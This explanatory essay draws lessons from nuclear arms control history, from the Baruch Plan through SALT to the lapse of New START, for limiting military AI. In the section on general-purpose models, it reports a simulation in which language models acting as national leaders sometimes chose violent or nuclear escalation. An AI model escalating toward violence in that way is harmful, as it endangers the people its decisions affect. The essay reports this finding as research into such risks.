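# Lessons and disanalogies from nuclear arms control for military AI

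## What are nuclear arms control and military AI, and why compare them?

Nuclear arms control is the set of agreements by which states, mainly the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), have limited their nuclear weapons. The United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in 1946, and the two countries first capped their long-range missiles in 1972. Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use. It includes AI in weapons, systems that advise commanders, and general-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, adapted for military work. No comparable set of treaties exists for military AI. People who want one and people who doubt that one is possible both cite the history of nuclear arms control to support their views.

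### What arms control limits

Arms control means agreed limits between states on the number, type, testing, deployment or use of weapons. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also count limits on research and production, and they point out that informal agreements and even tacit restraint have sometimes worked as well as treaties.

The kinds of limit differ in what a state gives up. A limit on numbers lets a state keep a weapon, but in smaller numbers than it might want. A limit on testing slows improvement by stopping the state from trying out new designs, though it can keep the weapons it already has. Limits on deployment restrict where states may place weapons, as when states agreed to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed and out of orbit. A limit on use restricts what soldiers may do with weapons in war without reducing the arsenal.

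In wartime, partial limits on a weapon's use have tended to fail more often than complete bans. Lamberth and Scharre cite city bombing as an example. Germany and Britain both entered the Second World War hoping to avoid it, and for a while both attacked only military targets. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Hitler ended the restraint by launching the Blitz.

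### The weapons and the treaties

People use "nuclear weapon" loosely to refer to several objects that treaties treat separately. The warhead is the part that explodes. A delivery vehicle, such as a missile or a bomber, carries the warhead to its target. A missile is fired from a launcher, which can be a silo, a submarine tube or a large truck. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range above 5,500 kilometres and can travel between the American and Russian heartlands in about half an hour. Some missiles carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs).

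MIRVs reduced the number of missiles needed to destroy an opponent's missiles. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 200 missiles to disarm its rival, twice as many as it has. With ten warheads per missile, it would need only 20 and could keep 80 in reserve. Such an attack, meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can fire them, is called a first strike. A second strike is the retaliation the victim can still deliver with whatever survives. A state has a reason to fire early in a crisis if it fears losing its second-strike forces, and can wait if it trusts them to survive.

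Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, trace the treaty era to this problem. Both superpowers put more warheads on each missile and built better defences. Each step made the other's deterrent less secure, and negotiators then tried to remove or limit whatever caused the instability. The table below includes a treaty against missile defence because a good enough defence could stop a weakened second strike.

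| Agreement | Kind of limit | What it limited |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline Agreement, 1963 | None | No weapons; it set up a direct Washington–Moscow link for crises |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Testing | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Possession | Acquisition of nuclear weapons by states that did not have them |
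| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Numbers | Launchers for ICBMs and submarine missiles, for five years |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Numbers and deployment | Missile defences: at first two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site |
| SALT II, 1979 | Numbers | Missile launchers and bombers (2,400 each), with lower ceilings for MIRVs; never in force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Type | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres |
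| START I, 1991 | Numbers | Missiles and bombers (1,600 each) and the warheads charged to them (6,000 each) |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), 1996 | Testing | All nuclear explosions; not in force |
| New START, 2010 | Numbers | Deployed warheads (1,550 each) and deployed missiles and bombers (700 each) |

None of the ten restricts the use of nuclear weapons in war. They restrict what states may own, build, test and station in peacetime.

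Most of the ten agreements have also ended. Seven were between Washington and Moscow alone, and of those only the hotline survives. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026. Russia revoked its ratification of the CTBT in 2023. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) notes that nuclear analogies became popular again for AI while the treaties they drew on were collapsing. The treaties that ended did not necessarily fail. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that observers generally agree both countries mostly complied with the limits on their arsenals while those limits lasted. Still, a forecast of an AI agreement based on this record should also estimate how long the agreement would last.

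### Three layers of military AI

"Military AI" covers a much wider range of things than "nuclear weapon" does. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody should criticise or try to regulate AI as such, even within the armed forces, because an objection to one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. The uses it surveys range from target recognition to logistics and office work. For arms control, dividing military AI into three broad layers is enough.

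Autonomous weapons, once a person has activated them, select and attack targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy is a simple example. Operators launch this small unmanned aircraft towards an area, where it circles until it detects an enemy radar signal and then dives into the source. No human approves the particular radar. The Harpy is decades old and does not rely on modern machine learning, which gives some idea of how hard it would be to write a treaty around the word "AI". Among newer designs, Wood and colleagues distinguish weapons that finish an attack alone only if they lose contact with their operator, weapons that act alone throughout, and swarms that act together.

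The second layer is decision support, in which software advises and a person decides. The US military's main example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a project begun in 2017. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley: Pentagon Finding More Uses for Maven* (2026), it merges sensor and intelligence feeds into one interface, where users identify targets, weigh possible responses and follow the results. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, and its uses now extend to supply and budgeting (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). The standard worry is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily, which can make the human decision a formality.

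The third layer consists of commercial general-purpose models that armed forces have adapted. The Pentagon offers several through a portal called GenAI.mil, which had 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley: Pentagon Plans to Bring New Models to GenAI.mil*). In May, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks. By September, officials were describing early deployments of frontier models tuned for military work, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent 2026) reported that the department was about to drop one major supplier from its classified systems. That change would take only a few months, faster than any state has ever changed the make of its missile force.

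These models also bring risks. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five off-the-shelf language models played national leaders in a simulated world, with options that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five showed a tendency to escalate, although they chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones. Most of them occasionally produced violent or nuclear escalation, and some of the jumps were hard to predict. A simulation is weak evidence about a real crisis with real officers in charge, but this one shows a danger that someone who thinks only of drones would miss.

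The three layers probably need different rules because they differ in what a rule could cover. Autonomous weapons are physical objects, so a rule can cover features that are visible from outside. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all small armed drones, autonomous or not, since outsiders can see a drone's size but not its software. For decision support, an adversary could hardly observe whether AI had a role in a rival's nuclear command, so a rule would have to govern what officers do with the advice. That is a limit on use, which is missing from the nuclear table. General-purpose models are difficult to limit because the military and civilian versions are largely the same, so a limit on building them would fall on a whole industry. However, training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects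 that a rule could cover.

In practice the three layers overlap, and a negotiator might have to deal with all of them in one product. Defence contractors already sell command software that assigns tasks to drones automatically, and Fujimoto and Benz expect such tools to incorporate frontier models.

### What the comparison can and cannot support

One reason to use nuclear weapons as the precedent is that no other field has such a long record of hostile great powers checking on each other. Baker counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, against only two major ones for all other weapons since 1945. Lamberth and Scharre think the present more closely resembles the years from 1868 to 1938, when the leading military powers met more than 15 times to control submarines, aircraft, poison gas and other products of industrialisation, with modest results. They seem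 right about the nature of the technology, since chemistry and the combustion engine had many civilian uses, as AI does. But the nuclear case is a better match for a contest dominated by two powers.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Hatz concludes that critics who list the differences often miss the point, because the analogy has several uses that don't require a close resemblance. People can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability, to warn against plans that failed before, and to make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. The analogy can be useful in these ways and still be of little help in forecasting.

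An analogy supports the prediction that states will agree on AI only if the feature that led to agreement in the nuclear case is also present in the AI case. For example, if the superpowers could accept limits on missiles because satellites could count silos, then the danger of military AI, however great, is no reason to expect a similar treaty unless there is a comparable way to verify compliance. The same test makes many differences between the two cases irrelevant. Fujimoto and Benz, following Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, list three: governments built nuclear weapons while companies build AI, nuclear weapons are physical while AI is digital, and AI changes faster than negotiators can work. Each difference counts against an AI agreement only to the extent that state ownership, physical weapons or slow change helped produce the nuclear agreements.

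Fujimoto and Benz are less careful elsewhere. After a short history of nuclear strategy, they suggest that a reader could replace "nuclear weapons" with "AI" and see a similarly tumultuous story. They may be right, but they assume, rather than show, that AI would also lead to a turn to arms control. They don't ask whether AI has a counterpart to the secure second strike, which is central to their nuclear history.

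Another problem, which Hatz notes, is that the nuclear age happened only once and nobody can rerun it with a condition removed. Researchers can partly address this by comparing cases within that history. Some proposals failed, some treaties took effect and others never did, so researchers can ask what changed between a failure and a success.

The main comparative works can be read as disagreeing about which features of nuclear arms control mattered. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas (2019) argues that institutions which entrench a norm can slow the spread of a weapon, and that organised "epistemic communities", networks of specialists whose shared knowledge governments accept, can help bring about agreements. He also warns that many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that arise from the ordinary interaction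 of parts in a complex system, so a promise to keep them under "meaningful human control" is largely inadequate as a safeguard.

Lamberth and Scharre argue that the success of arms control depends mainly on two variables, desirability and feasibility. Desirability is the horror or instability a weapon causes, weighed against its military value. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can comply with it and verify that others do, and how many states have to join. They conclude that a total ban on military AI is unworkable but that limits on particular applications might succeed. In their view, arms control works most often for weapons that are not especially valuable, which is discouraging because many militaries regard AI as a game-changer. Yet the superpowers limited nuclear weapons by treaty, even though these were among the most valuable weapons. Lamberth and Scharre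 think those treaties succeeded because only two parties had to agree and the limits applied in peacetime. If so, the prospects for limiting military AI could depend more on how many states have to agree than on how valuable AI is to any one of them.

Baker favors verification, which he thinks states could make manageable for AI if they prepared for it. McNamara argues that some nuclear lessons transfer to AI while others are false equivalences, and that the debate has considered too few of them. He would add strategic stability and reciprocal risk reduction, in which one power voluntarily moves first and keeps pressing the others to match it. He suggests that the European Union go first because it cares less about military advantage in AI. This may also weaken the idea, since the United States and China have little reason to match restraint by a power whose military AI neither of them fears.

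Six features of the US–Soviet case are the leading candidates for the cause of agreement. For each, a forecast depends on whether the feature produced agreement or merely accompanied it, and on whether military AI has it, lacks it or has a partial substitute:

- scientists who shared a theory of the problem and could reach their governments
- weapons that came in units a treaty could count
- satellites, and later inspectors, able to do the counting
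- weapons tests that outsiders could detect
- leaders' fear of catastrophe
- acceptance, on one view of the history, that neither side could escape retaliation

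## Why did it take 26 years to get from the Baruch Plan to SALT?

In June 1946, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once a system of international control was working. In May 1972, it signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which let each superpower keep well over a thousand long-range missiles. The 1946 proposal asked for far more than the 1972 agreements did, so part of the delay comes from governments spending years on something that neither side would accept. But the Soviet Union also rejected more modest proposals in 1955 and 1964, so the ambition of the 1946 proposal can't explain the whole delay.

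### The plans of 1946

The American proposal began in a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power agency. The committee's consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, first considered having states promise not to build bombs and international inspectors check that they didn't. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946, they concluded that such inspection held "no promise of adequate security". A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make explosive for bombs, so inspectors would have had to judge how the owners of a lawful plant intended to use it.

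The consultants proposed instead that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries would keep their power stations and research reactors. Because a country might seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, the consultants wanted to spread them among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

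Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, turned this into the official American plan. In his speech to the commission, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he explained how international ownership would make cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, an inspector who found one in national hands would know it was illegal, whatever its owner claimed to be doing there.

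Baruch also added penalties for violators, a subject the consultants had deliberately avoided, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb. He wanted punishment to be swift and certain, and he wanted to stop the great powers from vetoing it in the Security Council. He worried about time, since a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the whole system was working effectively.

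Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the same steps in the opposite order. States would first ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. They would consider how to ensure compliance only after that, according to a US Energy Department history. Gromyko also insisted on keeping the veto.

### Why the order of steps was the dispute

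The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish the bomb, but the procedure they were arguing over would affect where each side stood if the deal collapsed halfway.

Baruch's plan called for an early survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. The Americans could then have walked away with all their bombs and a good deal of knowledge about the Soviet programme, which Zaidi and Dafoe describe as a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead. Under Gromyko's plan, by contrast, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone had checked whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own.

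A better order of steps would probably not have solved this, because the two sides had different things to give up. Countries with similar arsenals can each scrap ten missiles, verify, and scrap ten more without either falling far behind. In 1946, the United States had bombs, which it could give up a few at a time, while the Soviet Union had secrecy, which it could not recover once it had revealed where its plants were.

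Zaidi and Dafoe identify a second obstacle, citing the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side may leave the other vulnerable to attack. For example, inspectors who located the Soviet atomic plants would also have given the United States targets for its bombers.

Western delegates had a fair objection to Gromyko's order too, since it required them to trust a ban that nobody was checking. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, pointed to the 1925 protocol against poison gas, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive. Thirty countries had signed it, and the major powers had built up large stocks of gas anyway. His example is weaker than it sounds, because the protocol banned only the use of gas, and Germany and the Western Allies did not use it against each other in battle.

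The veto mattered much less than the amount of argument about it suggested. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to threaten war, whatever the voting rule. The commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

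### Did either government want the plan to succeed?

A rival explanation, supported by good evidence, is that neither government was trying to reach agreement. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Both men followed the talks closely, but the cables don't show that either thought an agreement possible or even desirable, and Stalin wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had of agreement and kept negotiating for propaganda purposes.

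In one exchange in the cables, Stalin seems to accept inspection, but he was probably trying to make the Soviet position easier to defend. In November 1946, he approved Molotov's proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. A few weeks earlier, a Soviet scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it appeared to reject verification altogether. The inspection bodies would also have been part of the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

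The expert consultants who wrote the original American plan seem to have believed in it, but their government most likely adopted it for mixed reasons.

If the talks failed over the order of steps, a better design might save a similar proposal for AI, but better design would have achieved little if both governments wanted the weapon more than they feared a race. Zaidi and Dafoe lean towards the second explanation. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes, and they doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have changed the result.

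The episode can be read as encouraging, because a proposal to hand a whole industry to an international body became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, with support from some hard-headed officials. But Baruch and his team backed international control only as long as the United States made no substantial compromises. Many officials also expected to stay ahead for years. American planners assumed in one war plan that the atomic monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Officials who expect to keep a lead have little reason to trade it away, and this would apply to American or Chinese officials who think they are ahead in military AI.

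Secrecy may be a smaller obstacle for AI than it was in 1946. Governments kept atomic technology as secret as they could. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI research is much more public and international, so a state might have less to lose by opening up. That probably holds for commercial AI, but armed forces keep their own applications secret, and inspectors who asked to see them would run into the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

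### From general disarmament to partial measures

The deadlock of 1946 lasted for years. After more than three years of talks, a speaker in the General Assembly was still complaining that the Soviet Union was offering a ban with no effective way to enforce it, according to United Nations records. In November 1951, the United States, Britain and France proposed a balanced reduction of all armed forces, including atomic weapons. Each country would disclose in stages what it had, and others would verify it. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal the same month and again called for a ban, according to a US government chronology archived by ICAAD, a human rights organisation.

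By then negotiators had taken on a bigger problem than Baruch's, because general disarmament covered armies and navies as well as bombs. They came closest to agreement in May 1955, when the Soviet Union accepted ceilings on troop numbers that Britain and France had suggested. It also conceded that no inspection system could reliably find hidden atomic weapons. Both superpowers had been producing bomb material for years, and nobody could check the old production records against what was in storage. This made the 1946 approach out of date, because an international authority could have taken over every mine and plant in the world and still not known how many bombs existed.

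In July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The plan, later called Open Skies, required no disarmament. It would let each side see that the other was not preparing a surprise attack. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, dismissed it as spying. Like Baruch's survey, the exchange would have revealed much more about a closed society than an open one. The photographs would also have shown how few long-range bombers the Soviet Union had.

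The Americans soon photographed the Soviet Union without permission, from U-2 aircraft after 1956 and satellites after 1960. Khrushchev had refused to trade away Soviet secrecy, but within a few years his country had lost much of it and got nothing in return.

Khrushchev made the last big attempt at general disarmament in 1959, when he proposed at the UN that all states abolish their armed forces within four years. Two years later an American negotiator, John McCloy, and his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, agreed on a statement of principles, but not on what inspectors would be allowed to see. Zorin would let them watch weapons being destroyed. McCloy also wanted them to confirm how many weapons were left, because a state that scraps 100 missiles in front of witnesses may have 200 more elsewhere. The Soviet government regarded such checks as espionage. Satellites later made it possible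 to count missile silos without sending inspectors into the Soviet Union.

After 1961, negotiators made progress by seeking narrower agreements. They agreed on the hotline and the partial test ban in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and on keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit in 1967. None of these agreements depended on the others, so a dispute about inspecting armies no longer held up everything else.

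The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was signed in 1968, ten years after Ireland raised the idea. For years the main obstacle was an American plan to give NATO allies, including West Germany, a share in a fleet armed with nuclear missiles. The United States let the plan lapse in the mid-1960s, and in August 1967 it and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty. They agreed on the NPT more easily than on limits to their own arsenals because it mainly restricted other countries.

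Those countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to an article published by the IAEA, the planners of 1946 would have thought such a treaty insufficient, even if every country had joined it in a world free of nuclear weapons, because it left dangerous plants in national hands. Governments settled for a promise backed by inspection 22 years after Oppenheimer's group had rejected that approach.

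In return, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race. On 1 July 1968, the day the treaty opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the Soviet Union had agreed to talks on limiting missiles and missile defences.

### The SALT talks

Johnson had been trying to arrange these talks for more than a year. At a meeting in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, he and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences. Kosygin answered that defences saved lives and that the two countries should limit offensive weapons instead. A year later Moscow agreed to discuss both, and Johnson scheduled the announcement of a summit for 21 August 1968. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia the night before, and he called it off. The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, under President Nixon.

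The delegations first had to decide what counted as a strategic weapon. The Soviet side wanted to include any weapon that could reach the other side's homeland. That definition would have covered American aircraft at bases in Europe, but not the Soviet missiles that could reach only Western Europe. The Americans refused, and the eventual agreements left the aircraft out.

The other main dispute was about what to limit. The Soviet delegation now wanted a treaty on missile defences alone. Soviet missiles were beginning to outnumber American ones, and the Americans would not limit defences unless the Soviet Union also limited its missiles. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, worked out a compromise without the knowledge of the official American negotiators. In May 1971, the two governments announced that they would negotiate a treaty on defences together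 with "certain measures" on offensive weapons.

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the two resulting agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences indefinitely. The Interim Agreement froze missile launchers for five years at roughly the numbers already built or under construction. For land-based ICBMs, that meant 1,054 American launchers and about 1,600 Soviet ones. The Americans could accept the smaller number because they had more bombers and had begun to deploy MIRVs, neither of which the agreement restricted.

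### What changed just before agreement?

Historians and negotiators have offered four main explanations for why agreement came only in 1972: the Soviet Union had reached rough parity with the United States, both sides could count each other's missiles from space, both faced the cost of a race in missile defences, and new leaders were pursuing détente, a relaxation of tension between the blocs. The table shows, in simplified form, which of these conditions were present at each of five attempts at agreement.

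| Attempt | Rough parity | Counting from space | Race in defences | Détente | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No | No | No | No | Deadlock |
| Open Skies, 1955 | No | No | No | Briefly | Soviet refusal |
| Johnson's missile freeze, 1964 | No | Yes | Starting | Partly | Soviet refusal |
| First plan for SALT, 1968 | Nearly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Agreement to talk, then postponement |
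| SALT, 1969–72 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two agreements |

The ability to count missiles from space does not by itself explain the timing of SALT, because American satellites were photographing Soviet missile sites from 1960, nine years before the talks began. But SALT probably still required this ability. The Soviet Union did not accept inspectors at its missile bases until the late 1980s, and the US Senate would have been very unlikely to approve limits that nobody could check.

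Nixon can't have been the reason talks became possible, because Johnson and Kosygin had agreed to hold them before he was elected. Politics clearly affected the timing, since the invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks by more than a year. Nixon's approach to China may also have helped at the end, because Moscow invited him to a summit within weeks of learning, in July 1971, that Kissinger had been to Beijing. But the compromise on what to negotiate was already two months old by then. Détente seems to account for only months of the decades-long wait.

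The race in defences fits the timing better. The Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow in the 1960s, and the United States announced its own in 1967. McNamara estimated that a full nationwide shield would cost about $40 billion and argued that the Soviet Union could defeat it by adding missiles. The Senate came close to blocking a smaller version in 1969, when it split evenly. Cost alone doesn't explain much, though, because both governments had been paying for expensive weapons for twenty years, and McNamara said he would gladly spend several times as much on a shield that worked. The superpowers gave up a weapon that was expensive and many experts expected to fail. This fits Lamberth and Scharre's observation that arms control tends to work for weapons that are not especially valuable. Their low value also explains why defences got the permanent treaty while missiles got only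 a five-year freeze.

Parity is the best single explanation, because it also accounts for the earlier refusals. In 1962, the Soviet Union had only a few dozen ICBMs. It refused Johnson's January 1964 proposal to freeze both sides' missiles and bombers, which would have kept it in second place. By late 1969, it had about as many ICBMs as the United States, and by 1972 a freeze suited both. The Soviet Union kept the numbers it had built up, and the United States, which had stopped adding launchers in 1967, got a limit on a build-up it had no plans to match. Zaidi and Dafoe reach a similar view about 1946. They list parity in both nuclear and conventional forces among the changes that might have rescued international control, because it would have made an even-handed bargain easier to find.

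The comparison with 1964 is imperfect, however, because Johnson's freeze would have required inspection, which gave the Soviet Union a second reason to refuse. The explanations are also hard to separate, since the Soviet build-up both produced parity and made Americans want to defend themselves against it.

Parity and satellites probably worked together, because without satellite evidence the two sides might have been equal and not known it. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles, but satellite photographs helped show in 1961 that the United States was ahead. Military AI is harder in this respect because Washington and Beijing have no comparable way to count each other's capabilities. They could be level while each believes it is ahead, or while each believes it is behind.

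### How the treaties came apart

The 1972 bargain held for about thirty years. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He wanted to build defences against a small attack by a state such as North Korea or Iran, and he argued that the treaty belonged to a rivalry that had ended. The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles.

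The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew over an alleged Russian violation. The United States had accused Russia in 2014 of testing a ground-launched missile with a forbidden range, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the kind it banned.

The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. According to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the main obstacles to prolonging it were the war and American concern that the US arsenal might be too small now that China was expanding its own.

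Satellites could still count silos, but the other three conditions weakened or disappeared. Relations between Washington and Moscow collapsed, and in 2025 President Trump announced a new missile defence, the "Golden Dome". Parity also became harder to define once China mattered too. If the United States, Russia and China each had 1,500 warheads, any two would have 3,000 combined. An American planner who fears both rivals at once will want more than 1,500, and neither rival can accept that as equal treatment. Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model can work for three such powers.

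The presidents of China, Russia and the United States first met as a group in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint statement, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no limits on weapons and no date for the talks, and AI does not come up. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed the line about nuclear war in 1985, and the five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

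Other recent dialogues have not lasted. Under President Biden, the United States held three rounds of strategic stability talks with Russia and broke them off after Russia invaded Ukraine. It held one meeting on nuclear arms control with China in November 2023, but China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, which resembles Gromyko's demand in 1946 that the stronger side disarm first. Xi's statement before the Shenzhen meeting left out that condition, according to the Arms Control Association, so China's position may have shifted. But Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and that this was hard for him to do. If he described their position accurately, China has not dropped the condition.

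## What did scientists do for nuclear arms control, and can AI scientists do the same?

Between 1967 and 1971, the Soviet government went from resisting limits on missile defences to asking for a treaty that covered only those defences. Nuclear parity and reconnaissance satellites help explain why the superpowers could agree by then, but not why either came to see missile defences as dangerous. American strategists and physicists developed that idea, brought it to their own government and then argued for it with Soviet scientists. Some AI researchers now hope to do something similar for military AI.

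### What an epistemic community is

Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, explains that its members can come from different disciplines but have four things in common:

- shared values, which give them a reason to act. Nuclear arms controllers wanted to prevent nuclear war, though most of them accepted that their countries would keep nuclear weapons.
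- shared causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which policies would change it. The main nuclear belief was that forces open to a surprise attack tempt both sides to fire first.
- shared tests of validity, meaning agreed ways to decide whether a claim is true, such as calculating how many missiles would survive an attack.
- a common policy aim, which in the nuclear case was negotiated limits on the weapons that made a first strike tempting.

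A group needs all four to be an epistemic community. In Haas's scheme, economists as a whole are only a profession because they share methods but not a political purpose, while a school such as the Keynesians could be an epistemic community. Campaigners share a political purpose but lack the agreed knowledge. Haas also expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a debate if the evidence contradicts their causal beliefs, which seems optimistic.

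On this theory, their influence comes from officials' uncertainty about what a policy will do. A president who knows how many missiles the Soviet Union has still doesn't know whether building a missile shield would make his country safer. He needs somebody to explain the effects, and may not know what his own interests are until somebody does. Officials often don't notice that they need this help until there is a crisis. The influence lasts if members of the community get jobs in government.

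Haas claims only that the experts agree and that officials believe them, not that the experts are right. He concedes that earlier studies found scientists' influence on American policy to be slight and short-lived at best. When experts split into factions over ambiguous evidence, politics tends to settle the question.

### How the idea of arms control spread

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied this theory to nuclear weapons. No two nuclear powers had fought a war, so leaders couldn't learn from experience what would start one. They relied instead on theories and models produced by a fairly small number of American experts.

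In the 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, calculated that a surprise attack could destroy much of the American bomber force on the ground. They came to think that the vulnerability of nuclear forces to attack was a greater danger than their size. This suggested a kind of agreement that the disarmament talks had mostly overlooked, in which two enemies could both gain by limiting only the weapons that threatened each other's ability to retaliate.

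In 1960, strategists and scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, turned this into a programme. *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, set out the goals of arms control as a subject in its own right. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT, wrote the foreword and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few months later. Kennedy's Pentagon hired analysts from RAND, and in 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave the new ideas a permanent place in government. So when McNamara lectured Kosygin on missile defence at Glassboro in 1967, he was passing on an argument his own government had only recently learned. Adler traces the ideas from there to the Soviet Union and into the ABM Treaty.

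In a passage quoted in *Adler Emergence of Cooperation* (2008), a set of reading notes on his article, Adler argues that his approach explains why the superpowers thought of cooperation as arms control in the first place. This claim is only about the form of the agreement. Parity may still have decided the timing, but two equal powers could have negotiated about something else, or not at all.

The experts also disagreed with one another. Adler describes the community as several factions with some common ground. When the Senate debated missile defence in 1969, Wiesner opposed the American system, and Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's work on bomber vulnerability, supported it.

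### Persuading Soviet officials about missile defence

American and Soviet scientists met mainly through the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Participants attended as individuals, so they could discuss ideas that their governments hadn't adopted. But they still had ties to their governments. Soviet participants needed official permission to travel, and von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, describes some of the discussions as an informal back channel between the governments. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, study Pugwash as a political actor and use it to examine how scientists dealt with Cold War states.

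In 1964, American scientists argued to their Soviet colleagues that missile defences would leave both sides with more weapons but no safer, because an attacker could defeat them with extra missiles or with decoys and other fairly simple countermeasures. The Americans proposed a treaty to limit defences. Von Hippel credits Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, with helping to persuade their government to support the idea.

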